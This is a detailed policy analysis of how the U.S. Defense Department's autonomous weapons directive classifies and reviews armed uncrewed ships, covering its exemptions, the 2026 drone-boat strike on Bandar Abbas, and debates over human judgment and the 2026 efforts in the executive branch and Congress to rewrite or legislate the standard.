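Under the directive's glossary, software on a semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select targets. The directive's term is looser than "human in the loop", which Just Security treats as roughly equivalent. An officer could select an enemy frigate at noon and leave the ship's software to fire at three o'clock, when the frigate comes into range. The weapon would still fit the definition,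 even though nobody approved the launch at the moment it happened.

The operator may also select a *specific target group*, which the 2023 version defines as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a specific type, such as one model of tank. The 2012 version used the term without defining it. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls the new definition the most significant clarification in the directive (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

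A less noticed change is in the definition of target selection. The Department of Defense's 2012 glossary defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 this became the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination is clearly a decision, but identifying a target could be little more than recognizing it. Software on a semi-autonomous weapon may already identify *potential* targets, so the new wording makes it harder to separate the software's role from the operator's. If the software marks a ship on a screen as hostile and an officer clicks to accept, the officer has selected the target, even if the software did nearly all the analysis.

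### Why a homing missile can be semi-autonomous

Many anti-ship missiles find their targets with a seeker, a sensor in the nose that switches on near the end of the flight. Nobody has to guide a *fire-and-forget* missile after launch, and the seeker on a *lock-on-after-launch* missile finds the target only after the missile has left the ship. In the last few minutes of flight, the missile picks out the object it will hit, which looks very much like selecting a target.

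The directive nevertheless counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if the people using them follow procedures that "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected. The acquisition basket is the area the seeker can search when it switches on. In effect, the operator selects the target by sending the missile to a place where the seeker should find nothing else to attack.

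How well this works depends on the target's speed and the surrounding traffic. A missile flying at 480 knots takes half an hour to reach a frigate 240 nautical miles away. In that time, a frigate moving at 20 knots could reach any point in a circle of about 314 square nautical miles. If merchant ships are in the circle, the seeker might detect one first. If the launching force can send the missile the frigate's new position three minutes before it arrives, the circle shrinks to about 3 square nautical miles.

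The same missile therefore fits the definition well in empty water and poorly in a busy strait. The directive does not set a minimum probability, so a commander could argue that even a poor chance of hitting the right ship was "maximized" if it was the best available.

The directive does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, such as fire-and-forget smart bombs, but it does require realistic testing, a legal review, and training and controls that operators can readily understand. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, described these bombs as weapons to which the directive does not apply, which is true only of the senior review.

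### What the exemptions cover

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive exempts four categories, listed in paragraph 1.2.d. The 2012 version exempted three.

| Weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt | Exempt if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously: 1.2.d.(1) |
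| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a base or vessel with people on it | Exempt against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but could not select people as targets | Exempt against the same attacks, for "materiel targets" only; the weapon may now be somewhere else on the network: 1.2.d.(2) |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Not exempt | Exempt for "materiel targets", with no condition about the kind of attack: 1.2.d.(3) |
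| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming | Exempt | Exempt: 1.2.d.(4) |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is new. Under the directive's 2012 version, the Navy would have needed senior approval to put an automatic defensive gun on an uncrewed ship. As Scharre explains, it can now install a supervised autonomous weapon, even one like the Aegis combat system, without special approval.

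The exemption is also broader than the one for crewed ships. An automatic weapon defending a destroyer is exempt only if it is there to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve too many weapons at once. Scharre notes that this condition is missing for uncrewed vessels. The omission seems deliberate, because the directive's flow chart for program managers also applies the condition only to crewed platforms. It is odd that a weapon protecting an empty ship is less restricted than one protecting 300 sailors, and the directive does not explain why. The drafters may have reasoned that an empty ship has no crew to deal with slower threats.

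Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) does not require the weapon to be on the vessel it protects, so one uncrewed ship with a gun could defend several others. Under 1.2.d.(2), which now covers networked defense, an uncrewed ship could also help defend a crewed carrier automatically, but only against sudden or overwhelming attacks.

For uncrewed ships, the new version of Directive 3000.09 removed a requirement for senior approval and dropped a 2012 rule about what a weapon on an uncrewed platform may do when communications fail. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the new version made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. That description may fit most of the military better than it fits uncrewed ships.

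### An unarmed Sea Hunter

The directive does not cover Sea Hunter as DARPA built it. Paragraph 1.1.b.(2) excludes "unarmed platforms", whether autonomous or semi-autonomous. That paragraph describes platforms as either remotely operated or operated by people on board, and the glossary defines a remotely operated platform as one that somebody "actively" controls. It is debatable whether this describes a ship whose supervisor checks on it only occasionally. But paragraph 1.1.b.(7) also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so Sea Hunter would be excluded either way.

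The exclusion ends when the Navy puts a weapon on the ship. Human Rights Watch (2023) recalls a criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because they first entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. The 2023 version of the directive partly addresses this. Kahn (2023) explains in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that a system already in use must go through the review if it later gains autonomous functions that the directive covers. Adding a launcher that fires only at targets people select would not trigger the review, but adding software that selects the targets would, unless an exemption applied.

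An unarmed Sea Hunter is harder to classify if it sends targets straight to another ship's launcher, which fires without human approval. The two ships are most sensibly read as one autonomous weapon system, but the directive does not settle this because it takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate Pentagon dictionary. Just Security warns that autonomy may increasingly lie in a network of connected platforms, which would make rules written for individual weapons harder to apply.

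### A missile fired at a target chosen by a distant officer

An uncrewed ship that fires a missile at a target an officer has selected is a semi-autonomous weapon system, exempt from senior review under 1.2.d.(1). This is true however far away the officer is, and whether or not the ship steers itself or the missile homes on the target. The 2026 Saildrone test off Hawaii probably falls into this category because its combat system was remotely operated.

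The exemption in 1.2.d.(1) applies only to weapons "without any modes of operation" in which they are meant to work autonomously. Scharre names Aegis as a system whose modes have different levels of autonomy. If the Navy put Aegis on an uncrewed ship and kept an automatic mode available, the ship would not qualify, even if officers planned to choose every target themselves. It might still be exempt under 1.2.d.(3) if the automatic mode were only for defending the ship.

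The condition also helps classify weapons that can do more than their owners allow. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius, an attack drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The drone would be autonomous if judged by its abilities but semi-autonomous if judged by how people use it. Under the 2023 wording, its classification depends on whether it has a mode that is *meant* to work without the operator's decision. An outsider would find that hard to check, because the mode could be a software setting.

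If the officer selects a group instead of a single ship, the classification can become uncertain after launch. Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At sea, an officer might select five missile boats traveling together, and an hour later find them spread out among fishing boats. The officer's selection still covers those five boats, but if the software can no longer tell which boats they were, it is in effect choosing new targets.

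The early test launches, such as the missile launch from Ranger in 2021, would not have needed senior review, because those reviews begin only at formal development. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, and Breaking Defense gave Sea Hunter and the Overlord ships as examples of programs still at that stage. His description is slightly too broad, because the directive lists testing among the activities it covers.

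The Navy has been less able to rely on the experimental status of Sea Hunter and Seahawk since it began using them operationally in 2026. The directive defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", and the definition expressly includes prototypes. If the Navy gave either ship an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, it could not avoid the review by calling the ship an experiment.

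### A gun that shoots down missiles

A Phalanx gun mounted on an uncrewed Navy ship and set to shoot down incoming missiles automatically would be an autonomous weapon system, because it selects its own targets. If a person could stop it, it would also be operator-supervised. It would then be exempt under 1.2.d.(3), because missiles are materiel, the military's word for equipment, and the gun would be defending a deployed uncrewed vessel.

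The hard part of classifying an armed uncrewed ship is deciding whether anyone is actually supervising it. A missile that appears 15 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters per second, will arrive in 50 seconds. A sailor beside a Phalanx on a destroyer can watch the gun throughout an attack, but a supervisor on shore, responsible for a dozen ships over an intermittent link, might not learn about the attack until it was over.

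The definition requires a weapon "designed to provide" operators with the ability to intervene and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Supporters of the exemption could point out that this governs the weapon's design and does not require anyone to be watching at a particular moment. But if the gun mistook a passing helicopter for a missile, a stop command that arrived two minutes later would be useless, so a gun that depends on a link that slow arguably fails the definition. It would then be an ordinary autonomous weapon, and the Navy would need senior approval for it. The directive does not specify how quickly an operator must be able to act, so the Navy would have to make that judgment for each ship.

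### The same gun against boats with people aboard

If the Navy sets the same gun to fire at small boats that come too close, the classification depends on the word "materiel". The 2012 version barred exempt weapons from "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version replaced this with "materiel targets". Scharre thinks the substance is the same, and that the exemption covers weapons that target objects, such as aircraft and vehicles, but not weapons that target people.

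But aircraft and vehicles usually have people in them. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, raised this issue with Breaking Defense, giving the example of Spot, a robot dog, armed with a cannon. He said that under the new exemption, the robot could defend itself against enemy tanks without senior approval, "so long as Spot doesn't target humans". The tanks would have crews inside, and Kallenborn said there was "a lot of vagueness there".

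On the more natural reading, a boat is materiel even with a crew aboard, so the gun is exempt from senior review under 1.2.d.(3). Automatic defenses against crewed aircraft have long depended on the same reasoning. The distinction between materiel and people is weaker for a small open boat, because gunfire aimed at the hull is likely to kill the people in it, and a camera may recognize the boat partly by its occupants. If the software detects and targets people, the exemption should not apply. Even then, as Human Rights Watch points out, the directive allows autonomous weapons that target people if they pass senior review.

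The missing condition about sudden attacks matters more for guns than for missiles. On a crewed destroyer, an automatic gun would be exempt only if it was meant to stop something like a swarm of fast boats. On an uncrewed ship, the exemption could cover firing at a single slow boat if the Navy considered this necessary to defend the ship. A boat approaching an empty ship might be attacking it, trying to board it or fishing nearby. Commanders would still have to obey the law of war and their rules of engagement, which may well forbid firing at such a boat. The directive does not require the three senior officials to check beforehand that the gun can distinguish between these cases.

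### An order to attack any vessel of a given type

A ship told to attack any frigate of a certain class within a certain area is an autonomous weapon system, because the software chooses which frigates to attack, and it needs senior review under 1.2.c. Since 2023 the glossary has expressly ruled out treating a specific type of target as a specific target group, although Just Security suggests that the directive's examples only imply this. It remains unclear how closely the members of a genuine group have to stay together.

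An order to attack "the three frigates that left port this morning" would instead make the weapon semi-autonomous, provided the ship could keep track of them, because those three are a particular flotilla. Even if they were the only frigates of their class in the area, this order would differ from the order to attack the type, under which the ship would also fire at a fourth frigate that arrived later. That frigate might belong to a neutral country that had bought the same design.

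Having an operator who could watch and stop the attack would make the ship operator-supervised, but it would not change the result, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. Limiting the order to one area does not exempt the ship either, because the directive already requires every weapon it covers to stay within the time and area its commander intended. According to Scharre, this means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on where and how long they operate.

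The review could still end in approval. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz said, and Kahn writes that the policy determines only which weapons need extra scrutiny.

The word "defending" may offer a way around the review. Kallenborn said the word was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. If the Navy sent an uncrewed ship along an enemy coast with orders to fire at any warship that came within five nautical miles, the ship would cover about 1,080 square nautical miles over a voyage of 100 nautical miles. Its software would do almost the same thing if ordered to attack every warship in that area, but the Navy could call the first order self-defense and claim the exemption in 1.2.d.(3).

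The directive's wording supports an argument against this, because the exemptions apply to weapons "intended to be used" in the ways they describe, and combatant commanders need approval to use a weapon in any other way. If the purpose of the voyage is to sink warships, the gun or missile is not there to defend the ship. But that argument depends on officials being honest about the purpose. A clearer rule would limit the exemption to firing on vessels and weapons that are attacking, as the rule for crewed ships more or less does.

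### An explosive boat that homes on its target

An explosive boat fires nothing because the boat itself is the munition. Its classification depends on how it finds its target.

If a person steers the boat by video until it hits its target, the directive probably does not apply. Paragraph 1.1.b.(4) excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives laser-guided and wire-guided weapons as examples. A boat steered by radio seems similar enough to these to be excluded too.

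If a person picks out a pier or a ship and software steers the boat into it, the boat is semi-autonomous and exempt under 1.2.d.(1). The glossary allows guidance that homes in on a selected target. Just Security describes an aerial equivalent, early versions of the Switchblade 600, which could keep pursuing a target its operator had selected after losing the data link. A boat sent to fixed coordinates is also semi-autonomous, since the person who entered the coordinates chose what it would hit.

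A boat that enters a harbor and selects its own targets is an autonomous weapon system and needs senior review under 1.2.c. The defensive exemptions do not apply because the boat is attacking. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can likewise find, select and attack targets without an operator. If an explosive boat waited in a channel for a ship to pass, it would start to resemble a mine, and the Navy might argue that the directive did not apply.

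### The strike on Bandar Abbas

American forces used explosive boats against Iran on 12 July 2026. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, announced the attack the next day in *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026). It said that three Corsair uncrewed boats had hit the port at Bandar Abbas Naval Base, on the Strait of Hormuz, and that this was the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat.

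The claim is right for modern weapons but not for all of American history. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* points out that the Navy used radio-controlled explosive boats, called Apex boats, during the landings in southern France in August 1944. The Navy assembled 54 of them and 27 vessels to control them. At some beaches the boats cleared underwater obstacles as planned, but one caused heavy casualties on an American submarine chaser. At another beach most malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that were heading for friendly ships.

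CENTCOM's video of the 2026 attack shows a boat approaching a pier with a gantry that seems to be holding a midget submarine. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* noted that the video ends without a damage assessment. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the submarine's conning tower had been removed for maintenance, so the strike may have disabled a submarine that already could not go to sea.

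Little is publicly known about how the boats found their targets. CENTCOM's announcement does not describe their guidance. *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time* (Altman, 2026) reports that Rob Lehman, a co-founder of Saronic, which makes the Corsair, declined to discuss the boat's missions in the region. Some of the video came from the boats' own cameras, which is equally consistent with a person steering by video and with software using the cameras to home in on the target while people watched. Inside Unmanned Systems says the Corsair can reportedly navigate when its communications and satellite navigation are jammed, and that several can coordinate an attack, but nobody has confirmed that the military used these abilities at Bandar Abbas.

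Planners almost certainly chose the naval base before the boats set out, since a base does not move. If they also chose the gantry, or if an operator picked it out on a screen, the boats were either manually guided munitions or semi-autonomous weapons, and needed no senior review. If planners chose only the base and software picked the gantry, the boats selected a target themselves. Nothing published suggests this, and the military had no obvious need for it. Even at its top speed of 35 knots, a Corsair takes about a minute and 43 seconds to cover the last nautical mile, which is enough time for a person with a working video link to steer it.

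A month before the strike, a Corsair rescued the crew of an Army helicopter that Iran had shot down. If that boat was unarmed, the directive did not cover it, but the explosive version used in July was a weapon.

The strike is a precedent for using uncrewed boats as weapons, but it did not test any descendant of Sea Hunter in combat. The Corsair is a commercial design that did not come from a DARPA prototype. It is 24 feet long, carries about half a ton and probably costs $1 million to $1.2 million. Saronic's Marauder, one of the Navy's new medium vessels, is a separate, much larger design. While a Corsair on an attack mission makes one trip and destroys itself, a Marauder with a missile container would have to keep its weapons under control for weeks at sea, fire them when ordered and return.

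## What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires every weapon it covers, even one exempt from senior review, to have a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording of this central standard dates from 2012 and was kept in the 2023 revision. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the core of the directive was unchanged.

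### A deliberately flexible word

The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials have said that they want it left undefined. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that says the level can also differ between kinds of warfare and between functions of the same weapon. Human judgment in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it does not require manual control.

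Appropriate human judgment does not require a person to approve each shot. Suppose a commander decides at 6 a.m. that an uncrewed ship's gun may fire automatically at incoming missiles until noon. If the gun fires at 11, nobody judges that particular shot, but the commander has already judged automatic fire acceptable in that place, during those hours and against that kind of target. The Pentagon could count this as an appropriate level of judgment.

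Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and it allows autonomous weapons. The official may have meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on, which is a much weaker assurance.

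A flexible standard is practical because a rule strict enough for a cruise missile would make the Phalanx gun's automatic mode unusable. But a standard with no minimum is hard to violate. The *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. The directive's other requirements, such as testing and operator training, give the phrase some content, but the Pentagon can also rewrite those.

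### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a different standard, *meaningful human control*. Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase in 2013 and applied it to individual attacks. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, want a treaty that requires meaningful human control and bans weapons that cannot be used under it.

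Under the coalition's 2019 treaty outline, control would require the operator to understand the surroundings and the weapon, and to have enough time to think. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, and people should be able to intervene after activating it. There should also be limits on what it attacks, where, and for how long.

Much of this resembles the directive, which also requires realistic testing and limits on time and area. Neither standard necessarily requires a separate approval for every shot, since one attack can involve several. The main difference is that campaigners want a person to control each attack, while the directive requires that the weapon's design and the rules for using it allow enough human judgment. The campaigners' treaty would also outlaw weapons that failed to meet its standard, whereas the Pentagon applies its own standard and can change it.

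Just Security describes "meaningful human control" as being as ambiguous as the Pentagon's "appropriate" human judgment. That is fair if the phrase is read alone, but the coalition's list makes its meaning more specific, although it does not say how many minutes are enough time to think.

### Prediction, context and responsibility

The campaigners first argue that people control a weapon only if they can tell roughly what it will attack. Software that picks targets from sensor data can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, so an operator who knew only the 60 percent figure would have trusted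 it far too much in those conditions. Spray, darkness or an unfamiliar type of fishing boat might similarly reduce accuracy at sea.

To address this, the directive calls for testing weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, before anyone relies on them. Maven's poor results came from a test, so they also show that testing can reveal poor performance. A commander also may not need to predict every detail. If a gun attacks only objects flying toward the ship at the speed of a missile, it hardly matters which missile it shoots first. These arguments are convincing for narrow tasks in fairly stable surroundings, but weaker for a ship looking for warships in a crowded sea, because an enemy can create situations that the testers never tried.

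Campaigners also argue that whether an attack is justified depends on the circumstances at the time. A frigate that was a proper target at noon may be surrendering at three o'clock, or picking up survivors with a hospital ship alongside. On this view, someone who knows the current situation has to make the decision, because a person who gave the order hours earlier could not have known what would change.

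The Pentagon holds that commanders can exercise judgment in advance by choosing where and when to use a weapon. They have long done this with torpedoes and cruise missiles, which may reach their targets well after anyone last checked those targets. The directive requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input at its intended limits, but this helps only when someone has set a limit that covers the change in circumstances and the software can detect that change. A ship's software might detect that the ship had left its assigned area but fail to detect a surrender. The campaigners' point becomes stronger as the delay between the human decision and the attack grows.

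The last part of the argument is about responsibility. If a weapon sinks the wrong ship, and its commander could not have foreseen this and its operator could not have stopped it, it may be unfair to blame either of them. The weapon's programmers may not have intended the sinking. Human Rights Watch calls this an accountability gap.

The Pentagon replies that people remain responsible. The directive requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". But assigning responsibility to people does not give them the means to prevent a mistake. Just Security agrees that existing law still holds people and governments responsible, but adds that it may be hard in practice to separate the effects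 of bad data, faulty software, operator error and poor oversight. Good records would help, but it would still be unfair to blame a supervisor who never had a chance to intervene.

Many campaigners also believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it performs. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made a similar point when she told NOTUS, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Better testing cannot resolve this objection, which applies most directly to weapons that target people and less clearly to a gun that shoots down missiles.

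### One supervisor, eight armed ships

A supervisor on a destroyer might be responsible for eight uncrewed ships, each with four missiles and an automatic defensive gun. The ships may fire missiles only at targets that the supervisor has approved. Within ten minutes, each of the eight could send the supervisor a report of an enemy vessel and a request to approve it as a target.

Suppose a careful check takes five minutes, because the supervisor has to compare the ship's sensor picture with other reports and look for civilian traffic. The supervisor could then check only two of the eight targets in the ten minutes. Approving all eight would leave 75 seconds for each. The directive sets no minimum time, so the Pentagon could still call the supervisor's judgment appropriate if the supervisor was trained and the display was clear. Under the campaigners' standard, the supervisor would have to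 hold back most of the missiles or get help. Meaningful human control would therefore limit how many armed ships one person could supervise in a battle, even if that person could easily supervise them all on a quiet crossing.

Experience on land suggests that the time for each decision can become very short. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. One person examining them all would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many people shared the work, so they may have had longer, but Just Security questions how much scrutiny was realistic. It also cites reports that Israeli operators using a targeting system called Lavender often treated its recommendations as if a human had made them. Researchers have found the same automation bias among people supervising other machines, and it can make human approval a formality.

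The defensive guns create a different problem, because they may have to fire before the supervisor can react. The Pentagon would look for human judgment in the decision to turn on the automatic mode. Campaigners might accept this if the guns could attack only missiles and the supervisor turned the mode on during an alert, knowing which friendly aircraft were nearby. They would have more reason to object if all eight guns stayed in automatic mode for a 70-day voyage or could fire at small boats, because nobody would then be making a fresh judgment about the surroundings.

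The standards differ most over an order to sink any frigate of a certain class within a large square of ocean during the next 24 hours. In that time, a merchant ship at 15 knots could enter the square from 360 nautical miles away, so the commander would need to know about all shipping within that distance of it to know what the weapon might meet. If the order lasted one hour, the distance would be only 15 nautical miles.

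Senior Pentagon officials could approve a weapon for the 24-hour order if they were satisfied with its testing and limits. The order would probably fail the campaigners' test, because nobody could know the context in which the weapon would fire. A one-hour order in empty water has a better chance of passing, provided the supervisor can call off the attack. But a supervisor with eight ships in eight different squares would have to keep track of eight changing situations.

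### Senior review

Three officials conduct a senior review before a weapon's development and another before its fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, while the third official changes as the weapon moves from research to purchase. The Department of Defense text sets out what they must verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
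|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The weapon, its controls, the training and the rules for its use have demonstrated that they can |
| Failures | The design reduces the chance and the consequences of unintended attacks or loss of control | The safeguards against these have proved sufficient |
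| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | The results show that the weapon is reliable and effective in such conditions |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before fielding, the officials must also confirm that trained operators can understand and use the controls. The officials could reasonably ask to see one supervisor manage a whole group of uncrewed ships during a simulated attack, because a test with one ship would show little about how well the same supervisor could manage eight. The directive does not specifically require a group test.

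The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements, except the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define "urgent". A war in which the Navy was running out of missiles would be an obvious case, and the Navy might then want to field a weapon it had not finished testing.

No uncrewed ship is publicly known to have gone through senior review. This is weak evidence that none has, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The Navy could have completed a review in secret, or it may not have needed one, since experiments and weapons fired at targets that people select do not require review. A law passed in December 2024 requires yearly reports to Congress on the approval and deployment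 of lethal autonomous weapons, but the public may never see those reports.

According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. Just Security names one project that could eventually become such a weapon, Project Whiplash, which aims to build armed autonomous jet skis. These would be uncrewed surface vessels, but far smaller than Sea Hunter and unrelated to it.

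### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The June 2026 order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 is part of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers military and intelligence use of AI. The 90-day deadline for the rewrite fell on 3 September, and the memorandum requires annual reviews after that. As of 5 December 2026, the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text, so the 2023 version still applies and there are no known changes for uncrewed vessels.

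The memorandum gives conflicting indications of what the new version will contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews. But it also places accountability at every level of command and requires that people can monitor and correct AI systems, according to *Defining Autonomy* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

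The Pentagon had already begun to loosen its AI policies. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the department accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. These events help explain why some senators expected the rewrite to weaken the directive.

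Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that its existing directive could adapt to new technology. He still thought Congress should pass a law to secure the human role in decisions about force. Reliability alone would not settle the campaigners' objections, since a reliable weapon can carry out an order that nobody has reconsidered.

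Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) argued mainly from the military's own interests. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied forces, and that the United States might lose its bases in an allied country if an accident killed civilians there. He added that an enemy might try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

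The letter asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. One was whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons "in or transiting their territory", which would matter if an armed uncrewed ship entered a foreign port or followed a carrier through allied waters. Gallego also sent a copy to Emil Michael, who, as under secretary for research and engineering, helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development. Gallego told NOTUS about a week later that Hegseth's office had not replied, and no answer seems to have become public since.

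### What should count as a weapon?

CSIS argues that software that can select targets and direct other machines to attack them is itself an autonomous weapon system. It wants the new directive's definition to cover "any agent" that can do this without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a missile or running on a computer elsewhere.

This would help settle how the directive applies when one uncrewed ship finds a target and another fires at it. If software on shore made the choice between them, that software would be an autonomous weapon system under the CSIS definition and would need senior review unless an exemption applied.

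The proposal would not necessarily slow the use of such software. CSIS wants the military to start experimenting with autonomy immediately and to move people "onto the loop rather than in it". The proposal would bring more systems under the directive while accepting that they will need less human approval.

Just Security argues that the definitions need only an update. It recommends that the Pentagon decide how the rules apply to AI that both plans and carries out an attack. It also recommends defining a target group more clearly, partly because it is unclear whether a commander who approved a group is responsible for a mistake made after the group scatters. Clearer definitions would help the Navy decide which armed ships need review, but they would not establish how much attention a supervisor must give each ship.

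### The Senate's attempt to write the standard into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defense bill on 10 June. The draft would have made "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, addressing the complaint that the Pentagon can drop the phrase at will. Most of the text came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

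The committee also took material from *S. 4682* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Kelly wanted people to keep authority over lethal force. Just Security found that his bill came closest of those introduced that spring to defining human control, because it required commanders and operators to understand the situation in which they used a weapon. None of the bills specified how much time or information an operator needs. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill did require AI used for force to make no more errors than trained human operators, a measurable standard that Maven would have failed based on its early test figures.

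According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's draft would require people to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The weapon would have to send them enough information to monitor it, and it would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses.

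These requirements would be hard to meet on an uncrewed ship. Its supervisors would need a reliable way to receive information and stop an attack, even though its communications are intermittent and an enemy may jam them. Manual control of a ship like Defiant, which has no place for a crew, would have to work remotely. The records could be especially valuable because no sailor would be aboard to explain what had happened, but they would be lost if the ship sank before sending them.

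The draft also depended on testing by an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, which could leave too few testers to carry out the thorough tests the draft would require. CSIS reports that the Pentagon meanwhile requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops uncrewed systems.

The committee's approach covered attack-planning software as well as weapons. Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners had begun asking AI to decide which targets to attack and what to use against them. For armed uncrewed ships, a rule on planning software could matter as much as a rule on launchers, because the software may influence the choice of target long before an order reaches the ship.

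In its weaker version, the House committee told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the details to the department.

A vote to begin debate on the Senate bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against, and supporters made a new motion on 27 July (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee released a final version of the defense bill on 8 December (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

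It is unclear whether the Senate committee's requirements survived. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) have no section devoted to human judgment over force, although another part of the bill could contain one. The research title does have a section called "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", but this could refer to how long a ship must run without human help, which would concern its engines and navigation more than its weapons.

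### A new command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission statement is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It does not mention reviewing weapons or supervising their use, and the Pentagon has not explained how the command would work with the officials who conduct senior reviews.

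The planners want the command to have some of the buying and management powers of a military service. One organization might then develop an autonomous weapon, write the rules for using it and train its operators. This could improve oversight if the command gave supervisors of ships and aircraft the same training and collected accident information in one place. It could also put more pressure on reviewers, because the command's purpose would be to field these weapons quickly and the people setting it up report directly to Hegseth. The directive does not exempt such a command, so senior review would still apply unless the rewrite changes that.

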